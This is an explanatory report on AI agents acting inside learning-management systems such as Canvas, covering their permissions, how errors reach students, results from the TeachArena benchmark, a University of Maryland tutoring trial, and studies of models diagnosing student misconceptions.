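# AI agents in learning-management systems: errors in student messages, grades and quizzes, and how to check for them

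## What AI agents can do inside a learning-management system

A learning-management system (LMS) is the software in which a school or university keeps its course materials, assignments, messages, quizzes and grades. Examples include Moodle and Instructure's Canvas, which is the most popular LMS in the United States, according to Palmer (2026), in *Higher Ed’s AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows*. Most instructors use an LMS for the administrative work of teaching, such as setting due dates, collecting work, entering marks and writing to students who have fallen behind.

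Until recently, instructors worked in a learning-management system by hand, one screen at a time. They can now type a request in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out. An agent is a language model that works towards a request by repeatedly choosing software actions, known as tool calls, and reading their results. The newsletter On EdTech contrasts this design with single-purpose AI features, such as a button that generates a rubric (a table of marking criteria). An agent can take on varied requests because it works out which of several hundred possible actions each one needs.

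### One request, step by step

Suppose an instructor types "remind everyone who failed quiz 3". The model receives that sentence and a list of the tools it may call. The sentence does not include the LMS's internal ID number for the quiz, so a sensible first call is one that lists the quizzes in the course. The LMS returns their titles and ID numbers as text. The model picks the entry that looks like quiz 3 and makes another call to fetch the scores.

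At this point the agent has to decide what counts as failing, because the instructor didn't say. The gradebook holds scores, such as 11 out of 20, but the pass mark may be in the syllabus or known only to the instructor. Some students may have no score because they never opened the quiz, and the request doesn't specify whether they count as having failed. Daniel Guillo, who presents Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video* from spring 2026, avoided this problem by asking for the students who scored under 70% on an assignment.

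Once the agent has its list of students, it drafts a message and sends it. Glama's *Canvas MCP*, a guide to a connector that links language models to Canvas, shows that sending takes one call with four fields: the course, the recipients, the subject and the body. No field records why a student is on the list, so Canvas can deliver the message but cannot check from the call whether the recipients failed quiz 3, passed it or took a different quiz.

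In Guillo's demonstration, the agent wrote a remedial version of the assignment, gave it only to the students under 70%, and messaged each of them about the chance to improve their grade. These messages go out individually under the instructor's name, and replies go to the instructor. A student who gets one has no particular reason to suspect that anyone but the instructor chose the recipients.

Every call before the sending was a read action, which leaves the records as they were. Sending was a write action, a tool call that changes a record or sends something. The tools in Glama's guide divide in the same way across most of what an LMS holds:

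| Part of the LMS | Read actions | Write actions |
|---|---|---|
| Student work and grades | List submissions; fetch statistics for a student or an assignment | Grade one submission; grade many at once |
| Assignments | Fetch the description and settings | Create an assignment; change its due date, points or visibility |
| Messages and announcements | List announcements | Message students; post an announcement |
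| Discussions | List the posts in a topic | Add a post; reply to one |
| Pages and modules | Read a page; list modules | Publish or hide a page; create, change or delete a module |

When an agent misreads something, the error usually does no harm until a write action is based on it. Reading does raise a privacy question, because student records pass to the language model, though the connector in Glama's guide can replace names with codes first. Write actions vary in how easily an instructor can reverse them. An instructor can quickly hide a page again but can't take back a message a student has already read. Some write actions also change more than their names suggest. Glama warns that trying to update part of a rubric through Canvas's programming interface erases all of its criteria, and advises instructors to edit rubrics on the Canvas website instead.

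### Permissions

An agent in an LMS normally has the same rights as the person using it. Instructure states that its agent can take only actions the user is authorized to take. With the connector described in Glama's guide, an instructor's account gives access to the records of all students in that instructor's courses. A teaching assistant's account gives access to records in the assigned sections, and a student's account gives access only to that student's own records. If the agent tries to exceed those rights, Canvas rejects the request and returns an error.

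This keeps an agent out of other people's courses. It does much less to prevent mistakes in the instructor's own courses, because an instructor's rights are broad by design. An instructor may message any student in the class, move any due date and rewrite any quiz. If the agent sends the quiz 3 reminder to a student who passed, a permission check won't stop it, because the instructor was entitled to send that message. Olivia Quito, a product manager at Instructure, said in the demonstration that the agent looks first at the course the user has open but has access to all of the user's courses, including those from past years. If an instructor teaches the same subject every spring, the agent could find several quizzes with the same name.

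### Instructure's IgniteAI Agent

Instructure sells its own agent, IgniteAI Agent, which opens from a button at the top of nearly every Canvas page. In January 2026, Instructure released it to administrators in the United States, and to Latin American customers who host their data there, so that institutions could decide on access before instructors could use it. Instructors got access on March 11 (Instructure, *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-11*, 2026), and on March 30 Instructure extended the agent to Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region (Instructure, 2026). The agent is not available to students. An administrator must turn it on for an institution, and individual instructors can hide the button.

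The agent uses more than 500 of Canvas's APIs, which let one program fetch or change data in another. It can find students in a course and view their progress and performance data. It can draft and send messages, post announcements and manage discussion threads. It can build quizzes with several types of question, create assignments, and give particular students extensions or separate due dates. It can also sort students into groups or attach differentiation tags, labels that let an instructor give some students different work. Instructure (2026) added a way for administrators to post an announcement to several courses from one prompt. Before the agent sends, creates or changes anything, it shows a draft and waits for the user to approve or reject it.

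Instructure also publishes a list of what the agent does not do, divided into deliberate limits and missing features. The most important deliberate limit for students is that the agent does not modify grades in the Gradebook. Instructure's reason is that grading needs particular care, and its customers seem to agree. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026) reports a company survey of 1,125 people in which between 88% and 94% were skeptical of using AI for high-stakes grading or academic decisions.

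Despite this limit, the agent can read grades and act on them, as the 70% example shows. It can also change things that affect a grade, such as quiz questions or, in a course that deducts marks for lateness, a due date. Canvas also has a separate AI feature for marking. Ithaca College's *Canvas' IgniteAI Features and Nutrition Facts* says it uses the assignment's rubric to suggest scores and feedback for written work, which the instructor then judges.

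In spring 2026, Instructure listed several limitations of the agent. It could not read uploaded files, search the web, or hand tasks to other tools. It also could not run multi-step operations across large sets of content or courses in one request, and it stopped work if the user left the page. Its changes might not show until the user refreshed the page, so a glance at the screen might not reveal whether a change had gone through.

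Several of these details have since changed. In January, Instructure warned that the agent could detect which course was open but not which page, so users had to name the assignment or discussion in every prompt. In the spring demonstration, Guillo typed "this assignment" and relied on the agent to identify it. Guillo also used a single prompt to have it build a module for an eleven-section textbook chapter, with an assignment for each lesson. After Instructure's summer conference, ListEdTech wrote that the agent could restructure modules across 50 courses at once, and could find every student who scored under 70% on a quiz and send them review material. Instructure paid for the author's travel to the conference, and the article describes no independent test, so these claims are best read as the company's own.

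The underlying model has also changed. In its March 30 release notes, Instructure listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, made by Anthropic, and said it had fully tested the agent only in English. In the later demonstration, the label that discloses each feature's model listed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller, faster models. A school that tried the agent in March may therefore have used a rather different agent from the one it would get now. For the same reason, error rates measured on other models are only a rough guide to this product.

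Instructure has published no error rates with these descriptions. The available evidence is commentary from Guillo, who works for the company and teaches calculus with the agent. Guillo compared it to "a very enthusiastic TA" that needs oversight, called one generated lesson about 90% good, and admitted that "every now and then, it decides to go a little crazy".

### Connectors from other developers

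An instructor can use a language model in Canvas without Instructure's agent. Canvas lets users generate an access token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. Independent developers have written connectors that use these tokens. Many of the connectors are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside software. The changes an agent can make to a student's record depend heavily on which connector the instructor installs.

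The connector in Glama's guide can write grades, with separate tools for single submissions and for bulk grading. The guide recommends the bulk tool for ten or more submissions, and one of its sample requests is to grade 50 submissions against a rubric. It advises a dry run, a trial that changes nothing, before any bulk operation. *Canvas Agent*, a free connector for Anthropic's Claude, can also grade student work and post the results. According to its documentation, Claude will ask for confirmation before making changes. The restriction on grades that Instructure built into its own agent applies only to that agent, so an instructor at the same university, with the same Canvas account, can get round it with about ten minutes of setup.

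By contrast, *Canvas MCP Server*, by the developer cabrt, can only read data from Canvas. Its 23 tools fetch courses, deadlines, grades and feedback, mainly so that students can ask what is due. A model using it cannot alter a grade or post to a discussion, however badly it misreads a request, but it can still give a wrong answer that a person may act on.

Even here, the token carries the user's full Canvas privileges, as cabrt points out. The connector restricts the agent through its list of tools, but a different program with the same token could do everything the user can. ListEdTech reports that in May 2026 an attacker planted code in a Canvas support ticket, obtained an API key from the support agent who opened it, and used the key to extract data.

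### How many instructors use them

Few usage figures are public, and those for IgniteAI Agent come from Instructure, the company that sells it. In December 2025, Instructure (2025) claimed that over 30,000 educators were already using the agent, which was then in early-adopter programs and not yet generally released. The press release does not define what counted as use. In March 2026, the company said in *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for Instructors in the U.S. and Latin America* that administrators at "hundreds of institutions" had used the agent since January.

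Better data exist on the use of external AI tools through the LMS. Palmer reports on an Instructure analysis of the external tools that 19.5 million higher-education users in the United States used through the LMS between September 2025 and April 2026. Google's Gemini, the most widely used dedicated AI tool, had 87,788 users at 211 institutions, or fewer than one in 200 of those studied. The publisher McGraw Hill's tool had more than 11 million. These numbers leave out IgniteAI Agent, which is part of Canvas, and would also miss instructors who connect a model with a personal token. They suggest that AI use inside the LMS was still unusual in the last academic year, but they don't cover students' and teachers' use of separate chatbots.

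Price may slow adoption further. IgniteAI Agent was free at first and now belongs to Canvas Next, the most advanced of three paid tiers. When the free period ended, Stevens Institute of Technology took the basic tier, which does not include the agent, according to its *Canvas IgniteAI*. Ithaca College is withholding the agent from instructors while its technology staff study it. Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* lists it as unavailable. Three institutions are too few to generalize from, but they show that instructors who have Canvas do not necessarily have the agent.

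### From a record to a student

Whichever product an instructor uses, an error reaches a student through the same steps. The agent gathers evidence from the records, makes a decision based on it, and takes a write action that affects the student. An error at any step carries through to the later ones, even if those steps work correctly. For example, suppose a student who is retaking a course failed quiz 3 last spring but passed it this spring. If the agent opens last spring's quiz by mistake, it can apply the pass mark correctly and deliver a courteous message without a software error, but the student will still receive a note from the teacher about failing a quiz they passed.

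## How well agents complete simulated teaching work

The most direct measurements of how well agents do this work come from invented courses. In *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on TeachArena, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). They first released it in May 2026 as EduAgentBench, with 150 tasks. The current version, from August, has 354. Of these, 117 test judgment about teaching, 100 test tutoring, and 137 are workflow tasks, in which an agent must carry an instructor's request through to finished changes in an LMS.

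The judgment tasks involve no software. The model receives all the evidence in the prompt and writes an answer. One task concerns two learners, Avery and Blair, who worked through the same six-step procedure with a tutor. Avery failed the two hardest steps as the tutor gradually withdrew all help. Blair got every step right, but with nearly full help throughout. On a check a week later, Avery scored 5 out of 6 and Blair scored 3. A model that relies only on those scores will recommend more help for Blair. The session records support giving Blair less, because Avery had struggled without support and Blair had never had a chance to practice alone.

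In 100 of the 117 judgment tasks, a program checks the model's decision, and model judges (language models that score the meaning or quality of a text) check its reasoning. The decision counts for 55% of the score and the reasoning for 45%, but a zero on either part makes the whole score zero. A model therefore gets no credit for a correct decision without a valid reason, or for a wrong decision that it defends fluently.

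In the tutoring tasks, the model talks with a student simulated by another language model. Each student has a fixed profile of what they know, which mistakes they are likely to make and how they react to difficulty. Models scored lowest with the type of student who asks for shortcuts and wants answers confirmed, averaging 0.702 compared with 0.757 for the other types.

The workflow tasks come closest to what an instructor would ask of an agent in Canvas. They run in a synthetic, Canvas-style LMS with 126 learners and 1,058 quiz attempts, where the agent uses tool calls to read and change records. The requests include grading programming exercises, contacting students at risk of failing, and writing a final exam that focuses on what last year's class found hard.

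### Four layers of checks

One workflow task, set in a probability course, shows how the scoring works. The LMS holds midterm results for 120 students from fall 2023 and six students from fall 2024. The agent has to find which knowledge components (narrow skills or ideas that a question tests) were weak in both years. One was the law of total probability, which 40% of the 2023 students and one of the six 2024 students got right. Another was listing every separate case before adding up the probabilities. An agent could wrongly include the definition of conditional probability because the 2024 students did worse on it. However, 72.5% of the 2023 students answered correctly, and results from six students are not enough to establish a lasting weakness.

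After it finds the two weak skills, the agent must revise an existing slide deck, write a three-question quiz and post an announcement. Chen and colleagues check the work in four ways.

State checks are programmed tests of what the LMS contains after the agent has acted, regardless of what the agent says it did. This task has eight, which cover the named slide deck, the content of the slides, the quiz and the evidence in the announcement. All 137 workflow tasks include state checks.

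Order checks are programmed tests of whether the agent took required steps in the right order. The agent must open both midterms before it calculates or changes anything, read the deck before editing it, and finish the slides and quiz before announcing them. An agent that skipped the midterms might still pick the right topics by luck, and a state check alone would not catch that. Order checks apply to 123 of the tasks.

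Programs can't easily check whether a paragraph explains the right idea, so model judges do this. In the probability task, they check whether the slides, quiz and announcement all address the two skills that were weak in both years. All 137 tasks have a check of this kind, and 83 also have a rubric for the quality of the teaching materials. The probability task's rubric covers clarity, worked examples, relevance to the weak skills, mental load and engagement.

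The quality rating multiplies the rest of the score instead of adding to it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a task has just one state check, worth 0 or 1, and one quality rating. An agent that writes excellent slides, rated 0.95, but saves them in the wrong file scores 0 × 0.95 = 0. A simple average of the two parts would give it 0.475. Multiplying fits the job better, since students can't learn from slides that never reach their course.

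Agents keep partial credit for completing less critical parts of a task. They lose points if they expose internal software terms to users, or if they make so many tool errors that the run ends early. An agent fails the whole task if it breaks blind grading, where the marker must not know whose work it is.

State checks are common in tests of office agents, though some cover more of the records than others. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes WorkBench, a benchmark in which a program compares five databases with the correct outcome and counts unwanted changes. TeachArena's checks are specific to each task, so an agent could conceivably make a harmful change that none of them covers.

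### Results for 17 models

Chen and colleagues report results for 17 models on the August version. On the judgment tasks, the models averaged 0.893 out of 1. On the workflow tasks, the best model scored 0.704, and the average works out to about 0.55. The researchers warn that scores from different parts of the benchmark are not interchangeable, because they rest on different kinds of evidence. The gap between the two averages is wide, but it doesn't measure exactly how much harder the workflow tasks are.

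The average score of 0.55 includes partial credit for half-finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that the agents finished 55% of the workflows.

Scores varied a good deal with the type of work:

| Workflow family | Tasks | Mean score, 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains | 6 | 0.321 |
| Multimodal and other teaching materials | 8 | 0.472 |
| Communication | 20 | 0.519 |
| Feedback and grading | 17 | 0.526 |
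| Content, curriculum and assessment | 15 | 0.548 |
| Adaptive review and mixed workflows | 22 | 0.555 |
| Learning analytics | 12 | 0.566 |
| Documents, pages, reports and worksheets | 10 | 0.584 |
| Gradebook, goal-state and spreadsheet tasks | 13 | 0.623 |
| Advising, prerequisites and differentiation | 14 | 0.641 |

Communication and grading, where errors reach students most directly, are both in the lower half of the table. But the middle rows have similar results, and each is based on a couple of dozen tasks at most, so their exact order means little.

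The models scored lower on long-chain tasks, which combine finding evidence, reasoning about teaching, changing records or materials, and writing to people. They averaged 0.321 on these tasks and 0.559 on the rest. Long chains were the lowest-scoring task family for 15 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, which did worst on multimodal materials, and GPT-5.5-Pro, which did worst on learning analytics.

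Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.170 to 0.302 for that gap. They calculated it by redrawing the set of tasks at random 10,000 times and measuring the gap each time. The interval reflects chance in which tasks were included in the benchmark. With only six long chains to draw from, such an interval tends to be too narrow, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. As the researchers point out, the comparison also can't prove that length makes these tasks hard. The long chains may also contain harder individual steps.

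The results only cover models available up to August 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best agents would probably score higher today.

### Why the May and August results don't match

The May version gives a better idea of how often agents finish a job, because its headline figures were pass rates. An agent passed a task only if it met all of the task's essential requirements. Eleven models attempted all 150 tasks. Together they passed judgment tasks in 493 of 550 attempts (89.6%), but workflow tasks in only 216 of 660 attempts (32.7%) and tutoring tasks in 35.7% of attempts.

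No model passed half of the 60 workflows. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did best, passing 27 each. GPT-5.1 passed 86% of the judgment tasks but only 10 workflows. A school that chose a model by asking it questions about teaching could easily misjudge how well it would handle the gradebook.

The mean workflow score in May was 0.704, more than twice the pass rate. Agents often found the right quiz or wrote useful feedback but missed something essential. In one task, GLM-5.1 produced plausible teaching materials but left the assigned slide deck unchanged. Chen and colleagues calculated that passing every attempt that scored 0.70 or more would have given each model between 14 and 25 extra passes, most of them undeserved by the benchmark's own standard.

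By coincidence, 0.704 is both the May average over 11 models and 60 tasks and the best model's workflow score on 137 tasks in August. The August average was about 0.55. Because both the tasks and the group of models changed between versions, these figures don't reliably show that agents got worse, or that the best agent in August was no better than the average agent in May.

The pass rate is more useful to an instructor. If an agent messages the right students about the wrong quiz, it has done most of the steps correctly, but the instructor still has to write to them all again.

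### Long chains and repeated runs

Simple arithmetic gives one reason to expect trouble with long workflows. Suppose a request takes eight steps, such as finding the quiz, fetching the scores, applying the pass mark and so on, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance of getting all eight right is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

An agent that looks very reliable at each step would fail about one request in three. To complete 95% of these requests, it would need to get each step right about 99.4% of the time.

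This calculation assumes that success or failure at one step doesn't change the odds at another, but in practice it often does. A vague request can cause several mistakes in the same run, so the errors fall in fewer runs and more than 66% of runs have none. The agent may also notice an early mistake and correct it. But a model that performs well on short, separate steps may do worse at the end of a long session, which would push the figure below 66%. The calculation is only a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up. It can't predict TeachArena's scores, which include partial credit.

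The same arithmetic applies when an instructor repeats a request. If an agent sends reminders every week for ten weeks and has a 90% chance of getting the whole job right each week, the chance of ten correct weeks is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, assuming the weeks are independent. On average, one of the ten weeks will go wrong whether or not they are independent, but the chance of ten correct weeks can be very different if they are not.

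Researchers who test agents measure this kind of consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. When *k* = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. As *k* increases, it falls unless the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task.

Two agents can have the same success rate but very different values of pass^k. For example, agent A might always succeed at nine of ten kinds of request and always fail at the tenth, while agent B has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any of them. Both succeed in 90% of their runs, but over ten attempts at each request, pass^10 is 90% for agent A and 35% for agent B. An instructor could learn to do agent A's one bad task by hand, but would have to check everything agent B does, because it could fail this week at a request it handled last week.

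To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task more than *k* times and calculate the fraction of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failures. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 0.6.

A measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming puzzles, where a person can test several answers and keep one that works. It is a poor guide to how well an agent sends messages, because students would receive the failed attempts too.

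Chen and colleagues do not report how much the scores would vary if they ran the same models again, and leave that measurement to future work. An instructor therefore can't tell from TeachArena's published results whether an agent resembles agent A or agent B. Some benchmarks do measure this variation. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research projects, has each model attempt every task three times and reports the mean and spread over the three rounds. The spread doesn't fully measure consistency, because an agent could get the same total in each round while failing different tasks.

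### Limits of the simulation

Chen and colleagues describe TeachArena as a simulation and don't offer it as certification for use in schools. Most of the tasks come from mathematics, science and computing, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a history seminar, where the records contain more prose and marks depend more on judgment. The synthetic LMS is also fairly small. An instructor who has taught a course for ten years may have far more old quizzes for an agent to mix up.

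In other ways the benchmark may be harder than ordinary work. The researchers built in situations where a mistake is easy to make, such as a student whose grade is just above the cutoff for a warning. Many everyday requests don't involve such situations, so an instructor can't conclude from the May pass rate that two out of three requests in a real course would go wrong.

The researchers also did not recruit teachers to attempt the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison. A tired teaching assistant with 120 students might miss some of the same details. The results therefore show that agents make many mistakes by a demanding standard, but not whether they make more than the people who now do this work.

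Model judges check meaning in every workflow task, which adds some uncertainty because they can misjudge unusual answers. For the judgment tasks, the researchers tested whether scores depended on the choice of judge, whether judges favored their own model's answers, and whether length affected the result. They advise treating models with similar scores as nearly tied. Programs check state and order, so those checks are less prone to this problem, but someone still has to write the right test. In May, every model failed the same 30 of the 150 tasks, possibly because those tasks were hard or because some had faults. For the August version, the researchers re-ran reference solutions to the workflow tasks and repaired the defects they found before comparing models.

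### A trial with real students

An agent could pass every check in TeachArena without helping anyone learn. It might send a well-made quiz to the right students, who might ignore it, or do it and spend less time on the rest of the course. Only a study with real students can show whether the agent helps them learn.

The University of Maryland ran a randomized trial of its own AI study assistant in fall 2025 to test it before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes. The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered students' questions inside the university's LMS using materials the instructor had selected. It did not act as the instructor's agent, so the trial does not estimate how often an agent would message the wrong student or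 record a wrong mark.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course with and without the assistant, in a study of 2,379 students. It found that access reduced final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely students' results are spread.) Participation in the LMS, which includes discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Another draft, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, puts the drop in grades across all courses at 0.29, with weaker statistical support. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

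These are very large effects for a tool that few students used. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education professor Brendan Bartanen notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If 15% of the students in the matched sections also used the assistant, and it affected only them, their grades would have had to fall by 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. A drop that large is hard to believe. Access may have changed students' behavior in some other way, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which is a real risk with only 30 instructors. Bartanen's objection is strong, and the size of the effect on grades should be treated as unsettled.

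The trial still shows why outcomes need measuring directly, because grading the assistant's answers would not have revealed a drop in quizzes and assignments elsewhere in the course. The effect may also depend on how instructors set up a tool. Only two Maryland instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying one. *One Click Away* reports a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach students, and those assigned to use Khan Academy with it gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year. These students were younger than the Maryland students and used the tutor in scheduled remedial sessions, so the coaching mode may explain only part of the better result.

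## Acting on the wrong evidence

Before an agent changes anything in a course, it usually has to work out from the records what students need. It can get this wrong in four ways. Suppose an instructor asks for extra help for the students who struggled with quiz 3:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading the wrong record | The agent opens last year's quiz 3 |
| Reading an incomplete or outdated record | It opens the right quiz but misses six students who took it on paper |
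| Computing wrongly | It divides the number of correct answers by everyone enrolled, including students who never took the quiz |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion from correct numbers | It reteaches the topic with the lowest score, when the students' real difficulty is with an earlier topic |

A simple rule such as "use the newest record" can't prevent the first error. An instructor sending reminders needs this week's results, but an instructor planning a final exam may want last year's. One TeachArena task also includes a newer quiz on the wrong topics as a decoy.

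Nobody seems to have published figures on how often agents make each of the four errors. Chen and colleagues score whole workflows in a simulated LMS, so a low score on a learning-analytics task could come from any of these errors or from a later mistake.

### Missing and outdated records

A record can look complete and still lack the evidence an agent needs. *What Don't You Understand?* (Parker and Zavala-Cerna, 2026) analyzed five online biomedical courses with 3,802 enrollments. Students had two attempts at each question, but the main database table kept only the last one, so the researchers had to recover the first attempts from log files. An agent that read only the table would have treated students who got a question right on the second attempt as if they had known the answer from the start.

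A blank cell in a gradebook can mean that the student skipped the work, handed it in on paper, emailed it to the instructor or had permission to miss it. Suppose a student scored 80 and 85 on two assignments and handed in a third on paper, so its cell is blank. If the agent ignores the blank, the average is 82.5. If it counts the blank as zero, the average is 55, and the agent may warn the student about failing.

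Some evidence never enters the LMS. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that part of students' reasoning now happens in chats with AI tutors, where teachers don't see it. An agent that can read only the LMS won't see it either, unless the school stores those chats there.

Records also change after an agent has read them. If the agent lists the failing students on Monday and the instructor regrades quiz 3 on Tuesday, the list may be wrong, though nothing on it shows this.

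### How little six students reveal

The probability task described earlier, which TeachArena labels LW-02, tests whether an agent draws the right conclusion from correct numbers. The expected answer is that only the first two of these skills are lasting weaknesses:

| Skill | Correct in fall 2023 | Correct in fall 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Law of total probability | 48 of 120 (40.0%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) |
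| Listing every separate case before adding | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 2 of 6 (33.3%) |
| Definition of conditional probability | 87 of 120 (72.5%) | Worse than in 2023 |

One correct answer out of six looks far worse than 40%. To see how much it reveals about students in general, we can calculate an exact 95% interval, which contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which six students would give one or more correct answers only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which they would give one or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

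1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.4%

(1 − *p*)⁶ + 6*p*(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 64%

The true rate in 2024 could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. The 2023 result of 48 out of 120 gives a much narrower interval, 31% to 49%, which lies entirely inside the 2024 interval. The true rate may not have fallen, even though the measured rate dropped from 40% to 17%.

The same percentage is better evidence in a bigger class. Five correct answers out of 30 and 20 out of 120 are both about 17%, but the interval is about 6% to 35% for the smaller class and about 10% to 25% for the bigger one.

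Small classes are more likely to mislead an agent when it searches many skills for the lowest score. If six students each have a 72.5% chance of answering correctly on any of ten skills, the chance that two or fewer get a given skill right is about 5%. The chance that this happens on at least one of the ten is about 42%, if the results for different skills are independent. An agent told to find the weakest topic would often report a serious problem that doesn't exist.

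This arithmetic also weakens the benchmark's own answer. Two out of six gives an interval of 4% to 78%, which includes 72.5%. The 2024 results alone therefore can't distinguish the second skill from one that the task treats as sound, and the evidence for a lasting weakness comes almost entirely from the 2023 class. A careful agent would report that the skill was weak in 2023 and that the 2024 results are consistent with this.

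These limits matter most for decisions about the course, such as rewriting a lecture. They matter less if the instructor only wants to help the current students. Five of the six got the question on the law of total probability wrong and could use some practice now. One question is weak evidence about each of them, but an extra exercise does little harm if it is unnecessary.

The topics students find hardest vary from year to year, even in large classes. Parker and Zavala-Cerna grouped their courses into cohorts of about 200 or more and listed the ten lowest-scoring quizzes in each. On average, only about two-thirds of the hardest topics appeared on at least two of the three cohorts' lists. Some of the others probably just missed the top ten, but an instructor who rebuilt a course around one year's list would be working partly on problems that may not recur.

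### The same score can call for opposite responses

In another TeachArena task, EI-AFFECT-01, four invented learners complete the same algebra session and all score 3 out of 10. The model has to recommend what the teacher should do next for each learner.

Leo has slowed to 71 seconds per question, failed the same problem five times, and opened a hint without changing anything afterwards. He needs someone to help him stop repeating the same failure. Tom is working on material above his current level. He uses hints without prompting, has corrected himself three times, and previously scored 0 out of 10 on the same questions. He should continue, because easier work would interrupt his progress. One of the other two learners is stuck but still trying and needs help with a specific step. The other is losing interest and needs harder or more relevant work.

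If the agent sends all four students the same remedial worksheet, it may help one or two of them and hold Tom back. The record of attempts, hints and timing shows how they differ, but a gradebook doesn't include it. In this task the model receives that record in the prompt. In a real course the agent would have to look for it, and the LMS might not have kept it. Timing can also mislead, since a student may take 71 seconds over a question because the phone rang.

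### When the lowest score is a symptom

Reteaching the topic with the lowest score can be the wrong response, because many topics depend on earlier ones. A student who lacks the earlier skill will fail the later topic however well the instructor explains it.

Suppose 120 students take a physics test. Sixty of them can rearrange an equation, and 45 of those 60 get a question about acceleration right. None of the other 60 do. The class scores lower on acceleration (37.5%) than on rearranging equations (50%). But of the 75 students who got the acceleration question wrong, 60 couldn't do the algebra. If the instructor gives everyone another lesson on acceleration, those 60 will probably get stuck at the same step.

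Chen and colleagues test this with a 120-student pattern. The model must identify the prerequisite that is holding students back and explain how, rather than choose the lowest-scoring topic that depends on it. The weak skills in LW-02 may be linked in the same way. The law of total probability adds up probabilities over every separate case, so a student who leaves out a case will get the wrong answer.

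To find out whether students fail one skill because they lack another, the agent has to compare each student's results on both, since class averages don't show whether the same students are failing both. If those who lack the first skill nearly always fail the second, the first may be a prerequisite. But the pattern could have another cause, such as a week's absence in which the same students missed both lessons. Knowledge of the subject helps to decide which skill comes first, and the instructor can test the idea by teaching that skill and then setting the later topic again.

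### From wrong answers to misconceptions

Once an agent has found the right topic, it may still need to work out why students make mistakes on it. A misconception is a stable wrong rule that leads to predictable wrong answers. In a TeachArena task on subtraction, a learner always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which would turn 52 − 38 into 26. This rule explains all eight of the learner's answers, including two correct ones where no borrowing was needed. Carelessness wouldn't explain why the learner is right exactly when no borrowing is needed.

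A small set of answers often fits more than one rule. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) gives the example of a student who moves the decimal point too far when dividing by 10. That student's answers can look like those of a student who multiplies by mistake.

Models diagnose misconceptions well when researchers remove this ambiguity. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested 13 models on 60 questions about what a short program would output. Each question came with a wrong answer built to match one of 30 known misconceptions. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI identified the misconception 85% to 92% of the time in their own words, and 92% to 98% when choosing from a list. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that Instructure's agent listed in its spring demonstration, scored 87% and 92%. Real students also guess, misread questions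 and make slips, so these results are close to a best case.

Models do worse when they have to apply a diagnosis to a new problem. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) showed nine models one wrong answer and asked what the same student would write for a differently worded question. For example, a student who evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 as 13 has added 8 and 5, so the model should predict that the student will answer 11 for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north. The models solved 66% of the problems correctly but predicted the student's answer only 40% of the time. Seeing the student's working raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 15 percentage points, so an agent that can read only final answers is at a disadvantage.

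Spotting a mistake and naming its cause also seem to be separate skills. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked five small open-weight models to choose among 55 misconceptions, and the most accurate was right 54.5% of the time. The model that best detected mistakes in a mix of right and wrong answers was the worst at diagnosing them.

#### Tests with real students

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) had three models classify 100 mistakes from transcripts of real mathematics tutoring. The labels included a wrong idea, a slip in carrying out a correct method, and "not applicable" for cases with too little evidence. Two human raters labeled the same mistakes and settled their disagreements by discussion.

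The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0.52 to 0.60 against the final human labels, about the same as the two humans' agreement with each other before discussion (0.59). The models agreed more with one another (0.76 to 0.78), partly because they made the same mistakes. They tended to diagnose a wrong idea where the humans saw something else or no clear cause. The humans left 21 of the 100 cases undiagnosed, while each model left only 9 or 10. In one case, the recording cut off before the student reached an answer, but all three models still diagnosed a wrong idea.

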